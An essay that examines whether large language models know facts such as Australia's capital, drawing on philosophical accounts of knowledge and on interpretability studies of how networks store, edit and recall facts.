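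Robert Stalnaker describes knowledge as having information and being able to use it. An atlas has information but can't use it, so it knows nothing. A person may be able to use information for one purpose but not for another. A man may fail to name Canberra as Australia's capital in a quiz, yet board the right train to the capital when he sees "Canberra" on the departures board. It would be misleading to say simply that he knows the capital or that he doesn't.

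In *How Knowledge Works* (1999), John Hyman holds that knowing a fact means being able to be guided by it, that is, to do, believe, want or doubt things because of it. This correctly implies that the pupil whose teacher named the right capital while trying to trick her does not know it. If she then writes to parliament in Canberra, she is guided by his trick rather than by the fact that Canberra is the capital. Similarly, the model that places Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because of her married name does not know that she was born there. A model that says "Canberra" has a better claim to know, since its training text came from people who mostly wrote "Canberra" because it is the capital. But Hyman's knower does things for reasons, and it is disputed whether a network does anything for a reason.

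Knowledge could be an ability even though we say that the woman can answer the quiz question because she knows the capital. We also say that a man could lift a piano because he is strong, and strength is an ability. A harder case is a patient with total paralysis, who can't write to a senator or say "Canberra" but still knows the capital. Hyman can reply that she is still able to think and hope things in light of the fact. Knowing how to do something is also different from being able to do it now, since a pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play. Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, argues that all knowledge of truths is knowing how to act.

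Piccinini and Hetherington give a version of this view that is easier to apply to networks. They think knowing a fact means knowing how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, store traces of it and use it to guide action when needed. Researchers can look for a representation inside a network and test whether it affects what the network does. A network would have to ground its representation of Canberra as Australia's capital through other people's writing, just as people do when they learn it from a book.

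### What would count as using the fact?

A parrot that says "Canberra" whenever it hears "capital of Australia" has one response to one sound. A language model can do much more, even if it can only write, and writing should count as using knowledge. A prisoner who can communicate only by letter uses her knowledge of Australia's capital when she corrects a friend's travel plans.

Completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" is weak evidence that a network can use this fact, because it shows only that the network can produce the word. Suppose a user asks what to pack for a trip to the Australian capital in July, and the model suggests a warm coat because the nights there are often below freezing. The fact that Canberra is the capital has then affected an answer that needn't mention Canberra. This would be better evidence than a quiz answer for a person, too.

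A model that acts through tools can use the fact without telling anyone. Suppose a user who thinks the Australian parliament is in Sydney asks an assistant to book a hotel within walking distance of it. The assistant searches a booking site for hotels in Canberra, filters them by distance and pays for a room. A human travel agent would use her knowledge of the capital in the same way.

Real systems already do harder work than this. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (2026) notes that models can resolve complex issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. An agent that does this has to use what it has stored about a programming language, and it can often run the program to check the repair.

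Tools may not add much to the ability, because the model still produces tokens, and other software carries out some of them as commands. But tools give better evidence of the ability, because booking a hotel in the wrong city is a mistake even if the confirmation message sounds plausible.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul think that language models have a kind of knowledge of their own. They call it instrumental knowledge in *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023). A model demonstrates it by responding successfully enough to a suitably wide range of prompts, with answers that are often roughly true and relevant. The abstract of the published version (Yildirim and Paul, 2024) describes how a model comes to have this knowledge rather than what the model can do with it, calling it knowledge gained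 by using next-word generation as an instrument.

They suggest that this ability comes from inferring what they call task structure. Text on the internet contains many unlabelled tasks. A paragraph that starts "In summary" usually condenses what came before it, and an English sentence next to a French one is often its translation. A network can predict the next word better if it infers the task. So when a user asks for a summary, the network infers from the prompt that the task is summarising and predicts the next words accordingly.

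A system could do this with little grasp of what the words are about. Yildirim and Paul give the example of machine translation, which improved mostly through statistics rather than a formal account of meaning. A network might translate "Canberra is the capital of Australia" into German using patterns in how English and German words go together, without representing a city or a government.

Yildirim and Paul contrast this with the worldly knowledge that people have. A world model, in their sense, is a simplified representation of things and processes that preserves their causal structure. Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can use her model of how objects move to understand why. They think worldly knowledge is what philosophers have been trying to analyse when asking what it is to know that something is the case.

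They asked GPT-4, now long superseded, the balancing question ten times, and each time it correctly said that the ball on the box was easier. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which would work better for common words than for rare ones. A person who knows what spheres and cubes are would find the two questions equally easy.

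In the Canberra example, worldly knowledge would involve representing a country whose government sits in a particular city. A pupil who has memorised a list of capitals without knowing what a capital is lacks this. She doesn't have much instrumental knowledge either, because she can answer only one kind of question. A thermostat is a more extreme case. It responds very reliably to room temperature, but it does one task in one domain, so it falls short of the wide range of prompts in Yildirim and Paul's definition. They don't say how wide the range must be, and a satnav or a pocket calculator would be harder to classify.

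Saying that a model has instrumental knowledge is a weaker claim than it sounds. Yildirim and Paul say that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense, and they admit that supposing language models recover the causal structure of the world takes a leap of faith.

### The map and the traffic light

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), reject even the weaker claim. A map does not know the way home, they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such things, but the things themselves have none because they are tools. Goddu and colleagues say the same of language models, whose answers count as true and relevant only by our standards. On this view, a person who learns from a chatbot that Canberra is the capital of Australia knows it, and the people whose writing trained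 the network knew it, but the network doesn't.

They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists normally use for what a person or an animal learns from the effects of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever delivers food. The complaint is fair, but Yildirim and Paul could rename their kind of knowledge and keep the rest of their account.

Goddu and colleagues claim that language models can't know anything because they are not agents. They also claim that predicting what comes next can't give a system an understanding of cause and effect. Either claim could be true without the other, since a system that was not an agent might still represent causes, and an animal could be an agent with very little understanding of them.

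Part of their case against agency is that language models perform our tasks and have none of their own. That can't be enough to rule out knowledge, because a taxi driver knows the way to destinations his passengers choose. One might reply that the driver has a life outside work and his own reasons for doing the job. But a guide dog that people bred and trained for their own purposes also seems to know the way home.

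The comparison with a map also leaves out the map's reader, who has to find her position, pick a route and notice when she has gone wrong. When the assistant books the hotel near parliament, the user does none of this. She believes that parliament is in Sydney, so her knowledge can't explain the correct booking. The developers may never have thought about Australian hotels. The people who wrote about Canberra knew that it was the capital, but they had no part in choosing the room. If the network doesn't know where parliament sits, the hotel is in the right city even though nobody involved in the booking knew which city that was.

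Goddu and colleagues could accept this consequence. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, even when nobody knows that it is cold. But a thermostat uses the temperature only to control the heating, whereas the assistant can use the location of parliament in many different tasks. That difference matters if knowing is having information and being able to use it. Goddu and colleagues think a knower must also have interests of its own. If so, being able to use information in many tasks is not enough, and the disagreement is about what knowledge requires rather than what networks do.

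In their argument about causes, Goddu and colleagues describe someone who sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over. She can predict that green will follow red without understanding that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or that the sequence would stop without it. Goddu and colleagues cite evidence from developmental psychology that people acquire the concept of a cause through their own and others' goal-directed actions. They conclude that no amount of prediction could provide that concept.

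Two very different mechanisms can produce the same sequence of traffic lights, and watching the lights will not show what would happen if someone interfered with either mechanism. But a language model's training text differs from a sequence of lights because much of it reports what people did and what happened as a result. A person who has never run a medical trial can know that smoking causes cancer because she has read about the research. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that language carries abstractions worked out over many generations, and that a powerful enough learner exposed to it recovers many of the causal structures behind human thought. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it explains why the traffic light may be a poor comparison.

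Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network only to imitate records of an expert's experiments. It could then run its own experiments on new causal structures and use the results to reach a goal. It had learned from data about someone else's actions how to investigate causes, although it still had to act to carry out an investigation. Developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a model changes some code, runs it and gets a reward if the tests pass. The model learns from the effects of its actions, which is close to what Goddu and colleagues mean by instrumental knowledge, at least if producing a command counts as an action.

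Even if the argument about causes were right, it wouldn't show that language models know nothing. The person watching the wall doesn't know what produces the lights, but after enough repetitions she surely knows that green comes after red. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say why it is. The title *LLMs don't know anything* therefore depends on the claim about agency.

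### Do language models have world models?

In a January 2026 article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, Paul still doubted that language models know about the world. The article starts from the premise that they lack world models and a functional command of language. The linguist Kyle Mahowald and his colleagues introduced the distinction between formal and functional command. Formal command is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, while functional command includes knowledge of the things and social situations people use the language to talk about.

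The best-known evidence that predicting tokens can produce a world model comes from a model trained on Othello moves, whose internal representation of the board is Goldstein and Levinstein's central example. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) reports that the model chose a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 6.71 per cent for an untrained version. Yildirim and Paul find this encouraging but point out that the model needed more than a million training examples for a very small world. Othello's squares and pieces are also easy to list and turn into tokens, unlike most of the world.

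Yildirim and Paul found the evidence from ordinary language weaker. One study compared how language models represent colours with how similar people find those colours, and the correlation was only about 0.2. They give this result weight because colour has a simple structure and people write about it a lot, though they expected larger models to do better. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found clearer evidence in geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they trained probes that could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activity that the places' names caused in Llama 2 models. So those models contained something like a rough map of the world, though a probe's success doesn't show that a model relies on the map when it answers questions.

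A network can also predict very well with a bad model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always gave valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes, it contained streets that don't exist, and most of the networks did much worse when forced to take detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity, and that law changed depending on which data the researchers used.

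Vafa and colleagues trained small networks for their study, so we can't infer from the results how well a leading assistant represents the world. The results do show that accurate prediction isn't enough to establish that a network has a good world model. Detours are a useful test because they distinguish a traveller who understands a city's layout from one who has only learned common routes.

People don't have perfect maps in their heads either. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found in 1978 that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, because California is mostly west of Nevada, though San Diego is further east. We would still say these people know something about American cities. Yildirim and Paul themselves think that a coarse or partial world model is good enough for most tasks, since a detailed one takes a lot of computation to run. It would be unreasonable to demand a more exact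 model from a network before crediting it with any knowledge of the world.

The premise about functional command has become hard to defend in general terms. A system that repairs software has to get facts about the program right, not just produce well-formed sentences. However, *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* points out that models with gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still fail simple logical puzzles. People's abilities are uneven too, but we would be surprised if an Olympiad medallist failed an easy puzzle.

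More test results may not settle the matter. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people attribute the models' performance to humanlike capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Knowing the capital of Australia, though, doesn't require an elaborate world model. A network that represents which city is the seat of government, roughly where it is and what happens there has a model about as detailed as that of most people who have never been to Australia.

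### A library or a librarian?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries. She calls the models cultural technologies, like writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have found out. In her view, asking whether a model knows things about the world makes no more sense than asking whether a university's library does. This view explains why a user can learn the capital of Australia from a chatbot that doesn't know it, just as she can from an atlas.

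Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They argue that a model could write sentences that no person has written before and still be a cultural technology, even though a library only holds copies, because a new sentence can also inherit its meaning from the human text behind it.

They think new names are a more serious problem. Suppose a user uploads photographs of unnamed rooms in a hotel, and an assistant calls one of them "the Magpie Room" and keeps using the name. No author of the training text used the name for that room, so the name can't have inherited its reference from them. If a person had invented it, we would say it refers to the room because she intended it to. We can give the same explanation for the assistant's name if the assistant has beliefs and intentions.

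A defender of the library view could say that the name refers to the room only once the user understands it that way. Lederman and Mahowald say only that interpretationists, who can credit the assistant with beliefs and intentions, have a simple solution to the problem. They don't claim to have proved that models have beliefs, and they make no claims about whether models are conscious or intelligent. The problem doesn't arise for "Canberra", because people were using that name for the city long before language models existed.

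A model may also be a cultural technology and still know things. Before writing, communities relied on elders and storytellers to preserve what earlier generations had learned, and those people knew the stories they told. Gopnik is right that models pass on what people have written, but that describes their role in society and leaves open what they are like inside. A library holds books that give Sydney as Australia's capital alongside books that give Canberra, and a reader has to choose between them. A model that consistently answers "Canberra" is a little more like a librarian, because it has already done some of that choosing.

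A clock gives a definite answer without knowing it, and is a better example of this than a library. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, mentions the possibility that models are like reliable clocks. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells us something, and an indicator, from which we can tell something. A traveller is an informant when she tells us where she has been, and an indicator when we work it out from her tan.

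Almotahari argues mainly that present models can't make assertions. To assert something in the full sense, he thinks, a speaker must be able to cooperate with a listener, which involves caring about getting things right for the listener. He calls this attitude discursive respect. He maintains that those who show it are owed the same respect in return, and that we don't owe it to language models, so they can't have this attitude. Someone who thinks we might owe models something will reject this step. His opponents can also point out that if passengers learn a gate number in the same way from a computer's airport announcement as from an employee's, it seems odd that only the employee has told them anything.

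Whether or not Almotahari is right about assertion, a system could know things without being able to assert them in his sense. A captured spy who refuses to cooperate knows things, and so does a hermit who never speaks to anyone. The distinction between informants and indicators remains useful, because it shows that a user can learn something from a network even if the network doesn't know it. She can learn the time from a clock, which doesn't know the time, and she could learn the capital of Australia from a network in the same way. But the network might know it too, since a teacher still knows what she has taught a pupil.

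### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the surface, but it learns to predict what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The other person doesn't notice during small talk, but then a bear attacks them and they ask how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "sticks" refer to.

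A current chatbot can easily suggest ways to fend off a bear with sticks. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, since the chatbot has read far more about bears than their octopus could have overheard, but it makes their story less persuasive. If a system can give useful advice about bears in unfamiliar situations, a critic who says it still hasn't learned what "bear" means has to explain what is missing.

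Ellie Pavlick (2023), among others, defended text-trained models against this sort of criticism. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, she argued that they can serve as plausible models of how people understand language. Gomes and Shyam instead ask what the octopus could know. They treat the claim that its messages are empty as a claim that it lacks knowledge about the surface, and then argue that such knowledge doesn't require direct contact with the things it is about.

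They rely on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge from which someone successfully infers further knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Johannes Kepler inferred from those observations that planets travel in ellipses, and Isaac Newton used Kepler's conclusion to infer the law of gravity. On Bird's view, Kepler's law was evidence for Newton even though Kepler had inferred it rather than seen it. Like the adult who has forgotten her geography lesson, Bird still knows the melting point of lead but can't remember how he learned it.

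Gomes and Shyam then compare the octopus's position with ours in relation to viruses and quarks. Nobody sees a quark. Physicists use a great deal of theory to interpret numbers and graphs on a screen, yet we say they know about quarks. Gomes and Shyam think the octopus might come to know about the surface too, if the people on the islands described enough of what went on around them.

Physicists can see the screen. They learned words like "number" and "screen" by dealing with the things themselves, and they use those words to explain the rest. The octopus hasn't learned any words this way for things on the surface. This makes it harder to see how it could start learning what the messages mean, but it doesn't show that it can't. The order of words in the messages depends on what happens on the islands, and the Othello model used lists of moves to recover the layout of a board it had never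 seen.

Canberra is also an easier case than a bear. A bear has a shape and a smell, so someone who has never met one may well be missing something. But nobody can see that a city is a capital. A tourist outside Parliament House learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia from signs, guidebooks and other people, as a reader in Oslo does. Someone who thinks the octopus can't understand the words it overhears will still deny that it could learn this fact, but not because it has never visited Canberra.

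Gomes and Shyam give another argument that AI systems already have knowledge. Human players have learned new strategies for chess and Go from AI systems, and biologists have learned from AI predictions of how proteins fold. If that information served as evidence for further knowledge, then on Bird's view it was itself knowledge. But this doesn't show who had the knowledge. A thermometer reading can be evidence that a patient has a fever, but it is the nurse who knows the reading. To show that the system had knowledge too, Gomes and Shyam need their other claim, that models draw inferences from their own beliefs.

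## Is a fact stored in a network's weights a fact the network knows?

A language model's weights can contain the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but an atlas can also contain that fact without knowing it. Whether the model knows it depends partly on how it retrieves the fact and whether it can do so when needed.

### How a language model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the steps in recalling a fact for two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used only incomplete sentences that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models completed with "Apple". In this example, Beats Music is the subject and ownership is the relation.

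First, the early perceptron layers enrich the subject by adding associated material at the position of its last token. Researchers can convert the activity at any position into a ranked list of words, using the operation that turns the last layer's activity into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words at the subject's last token also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Geva and colleagues found that switching off ten early perceptron layers reduced that share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

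Next, information about the relation reaches the last position, where the network predicts the next word. Geva and colleagues showed this by blocking the flow of information from earlier positions to the last one, a few layers at a time. Blocking information from the words for the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking information from the subject lowered that probability by up to 60 per cent, but only in higher layers, so the relation arrives before the subject does.

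Finally, the network's upper attention layers extract the answer. In 68 per cent of the sentences, the word the network went on to predict was the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own list, so these layers were selecting it from among many others.

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the network would collect information related to Australia at the word "Australia", which might include kangaroos, Sydney and Canberra. The information that the next word should be a capital would move to the word "is", and the upper attention layers would then select "Canberra".

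Later work complicates this account. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) that respond to the relation and almost ignore the subject. In a sentence about Australia's capital, such heads would make Paris and Tokyo more probable as well as Canberra, and other parts of the network would have to favour Canberra. This seems less true of larger models. Saynova and colleagues also later found many probable shortcuts in what appear to be the same GPT-2 sentences, so some of these averages may mix recall with guessing.

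### Editing one fact at a time

If a fact is stored in a particular place in a network, it should be possible to change it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began by looking for the place, using the scramble-and-restore test that Saynova and colleagues later applied to shortcuts. Scrambling the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. At the last token of the name, restoring the output of middle perceptron layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention layers recovered only 1.6. They concluded that the middle perceptron layers store the facts.

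They then treated one matrix of weights in such a layer, *W*, as a lookup table. A vector *k*, the key, stands for the subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives another vector, the value, which carries what the network has stored about that subject. To insert a new fact, they calculated the subject's key *k*\* and a value *v*\* that would make the network give the new answer. They then replaced *W* with

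*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ.

Here *C* is a matrix that summarises the keys in ordinary text, and *Λ* is a vector proportional to the difference between *v*\* and the old value. The new matrix returns exactly *v*\* for the key *k*\*. For any other key *k*, the result changes by *Λ* multiplied by the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, which is close to zero if *k* and *k*\* are sufficiently different.

The method worked well on 7,500 false claims in GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the false answer was almost always more probable than the true one, and it was still more probable in 96.4 per cent of cases when the sentence was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. In one edit, Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote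 that Curie had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, but it did not change the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine.

Meng and colleagues say on their project page that knowing a fact differs from repeating words by rote, because knowledge generalises across contexts. This standard is reasonable, and later studies applied it more strictly.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layer where a fact seems to be stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J could complete, they compared the effect of restoring each layer with the success of an edit there. The two were almost unrelated, and at the layer normally edited, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding where the fact seemed to be stored raised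 this only to 94.8 per cent.

Editing nearly any layer could change the answer, including layers that seemed to play no part in recalling the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the network had stored the fact.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubt that the edited item is a fact. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction.

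Niu and colleagues also examined "knowledge neurons", groups of two to five units that earlier researchers had linked to single facts. The same search found units for grammar, such as one for plural words like "these" and "those". Switching off such units reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which merely tends to occur with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that perceptron layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

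The Ottawa example is good evidence that the edited model doesn't believe Rome is the capital of Canada. A person who believed that would agree to it whether the sentence named the city or the country first. The example is weaker evidence about facts a model learned in training, because editing inserts one association, while training text presents a capital in many sentences and in both orders. The grammar result doesn't show much either way. A fluent speaker knows which nouns go with "these", so a mechanism that handles both grammar and capitals could be handling two kinds of knowledge.

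### Can a network have separate beliefs if its facts share the same weights?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that a network which stores everything across the same weights has no beliefs at all. They start from the ordinary assumption that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and produce effects, which they call propositional modularity. A person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. One belief can also affect a person's thinking while another is idle. Suppose a butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler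 is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one did.

They then trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They coded each sentence as 16 binary digits. Sixteen input units passed these digits to four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in the training set.

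Each judgement drew on many of the same weights, so no part of the network corresponded to the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues also trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as the extra belief, whereas an extra line in a written list would be easy to find. They argue that it also makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact about fur played a part in the judgement about paws.

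They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then nobody has beliefs, just as nothing contains phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way. The argument therefore helps someone who thinks that people know the capital of Australia and networks don't only if that person can also show that brains store facts separately.

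Ramsey and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network processes that sentence. They answer that such patterns disappear at once, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without often thinking about it. Another is that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They object that these dispositions can't be active or idle one at a time, as Clouseau's beliefs can. A third is that the network does store facts separately, in a way nobody has noticed, just as a computer may scatter a sentence across its memory and still delete that sentence alone. They admit that finding such a system in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to find one.

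Other philosophers reject the starting point. Radu Bogdan denies that ordinary talk about beliefs is a theory of how the mind is built. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that quantum physics may not bear out our everyday picture of tables and chairs, but this doesn't imply that there aren't any. Schwitzgebel's dispositional account supports the same reply, because it doesn't require a separate part of the mind for each belief. Clouseau is still a problem, because we do think he reached his conclusion from one belief or the other.

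The editing results are the sort of discovery that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to make. An editor can change Curie's field and leave Millikan's alone, much as Henry forgot only where his keys were. The formula for the edit shows how facts that share weights can still have separate effects. The edit can alter weights throughout the matrix, but it makes a noticeable difference only when the network processes a key vector similar to Curie's. Experiments that block or restore activity also give some meaning to the question about Clouseau, since they can show which parts of the computation a particular answer depended on.

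But Hase and colleagues found that a new association can override an old one from elsewhere in the network, so the edits don't show that the network had stored the original facts separately. They also don't show that a single edit changes a belief. If an edited network gives Rome as the capital of Canada in one word order but still gives Ottawa in the other, the edit has changed something smaller than a belief, whether or not it carries over to related facts.

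### Facts a model can recite but not report

A model can reproduce a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. One began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

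They trained small models on all the biographies, then on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half. The earlier questions could not give away the answers, and because the people were invented, the models could not have read about them elsewhere. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts these biographies, adds that if no fact can be derived from the others, a right answer must come from recall rather than reasoning.

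| What the model read about each person | Right answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| one biography | 9.7% |
| five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| one set of six sentences, in five different orders | 70% |
| five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the text. When given a biography, they predicted the first token of each fact with over 99 per cent accuracy. A model more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better at answering questions. Most of the few right answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name in the text.

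Probes showed how the models that could answer differed from those that couldn't. In a model that had seen only one biography of each person, a probe could identify the employer only 2 per cent of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to get the employer from all the preceding details together, such as the birth date and university. In models trained on varied biographies, a probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text. These models had attached the facts to the person's name, which is what a question provides.

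People can store things in a similar way. A woman may be able to recall the third line of a song only by singing the first two. We would still say she knows the third line, because she can sing the first two silently and then answer. The models had to answer straight after the question, and they might have done better if they could have recited the biography first.

Mixing questions into the training also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about others. Ordinary training text gives the capital of Australia in so many wordings that a model should have no trouble answering questions about it. A model might have seen Ngerulmud named as the capital of Palau only once,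 which makes that fact more like an employer in the first row, though having read about other capitals in many wordings may help.

### Facts that answers don't show

A model can also store a fact and still give a wrong answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2 per cent of the time, but in its top five 57.9 per cent of the time.

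Someone who says that Australia's capital is Sydney, but would have said Canberra on her second try, may have stored the right answer or may just be listing Australian cities. In a network, the attention heads described in *Summing Up the Facts* make answers of the right type more probable whatever the subject, so an answer can reach the top five without the network having linked it to that subject.

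*Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, offers a stricter test. It compares two ways of ranking possible answers to a question. An external method uses only the model's observable outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer. An internal method can use activity inside the network, for example through a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any external method does. The internal method did better in all three models they tested, with an average relative improvement of 40 per cent.

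This is good evidence that the networks contain information about which answers are right that their outputs don't reveal. It is less clear whether this information counts as knowledge. Researchers can use a trained probe to pick out the right answer, but the network itself may still give the wrong one. In that case the internal signal fails the condition of use that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief.

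### Empty shelves or lost keys

So a model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common each cause is by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. Their test for knowing a fact was harder, requiring the model to be right more than half the time on each of four questions, two asking where Oasis first played and two asking which band first played at the Boardwalk.

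GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But when they didn't write out any reasoning, the leading models failed the test of knowledge on about a quarter to a third of them. Obscure facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited.

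The order of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74 per cent when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, so the models could pick out answers that they could not produce. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

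When models trained to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. These questions don't require a chain of steps, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mostly helps the model find what it has stored. Even with reasoning, the best models failed on 11 or 12 per cent of the facts.

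Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that a model could guess, but the passages in the storage test were about 100 words long, and that much context may still have helped the models guess some. They may therefore have overestimated how much the models had stored. Their results also concern Wikipedia, which developers are likely to use heavily in training.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues that limited storage remains a source of errors, even about facts that a model saw in training. Suppose a network has *B* bits of memory for *M* unrelated facts, each with *K* equally likely answers. Identifying one answer takes log₂ *K* bits, so if *B*/*M* is smaller than that, the network must get some facts wrong. If each answer is one of 1,000 cities, for example, each fact needs about 10 bits, and a network with only 8 bits per fact can't store them all exactly. It can store more if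 the facts follow patterns, because then fewer of them are independent. This suggests a case between not storing a fact and storing it but being unable to recall it, in which the network has stored only part of the fact. Similarly, a person might remember only that Palau's capital has a long name beginning with "Ng".

### A word on the tip of the tongue and an encyclopedia on the shelf

Suppose a woman is asked for the capital of Australia and says, "I know this, it's on the tip of my tongue." She rejects Sydney, thinks back to a geography lesson, and after a minute says "Canberra". Most people would agree that she knew it all along. Her neighbour has never heard of Canberra but owns an encyclopedia. He can find the answer there in less than a minute, but he doesn't know it until he looks it up.

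So speed doesn't distinguish the two cases. The woman retrieves the answer from her own memory and recognises it as the one she was looking for. The neighbour has to read the answer in the encyclopedia, and he would have believed it if it had said Sydney.

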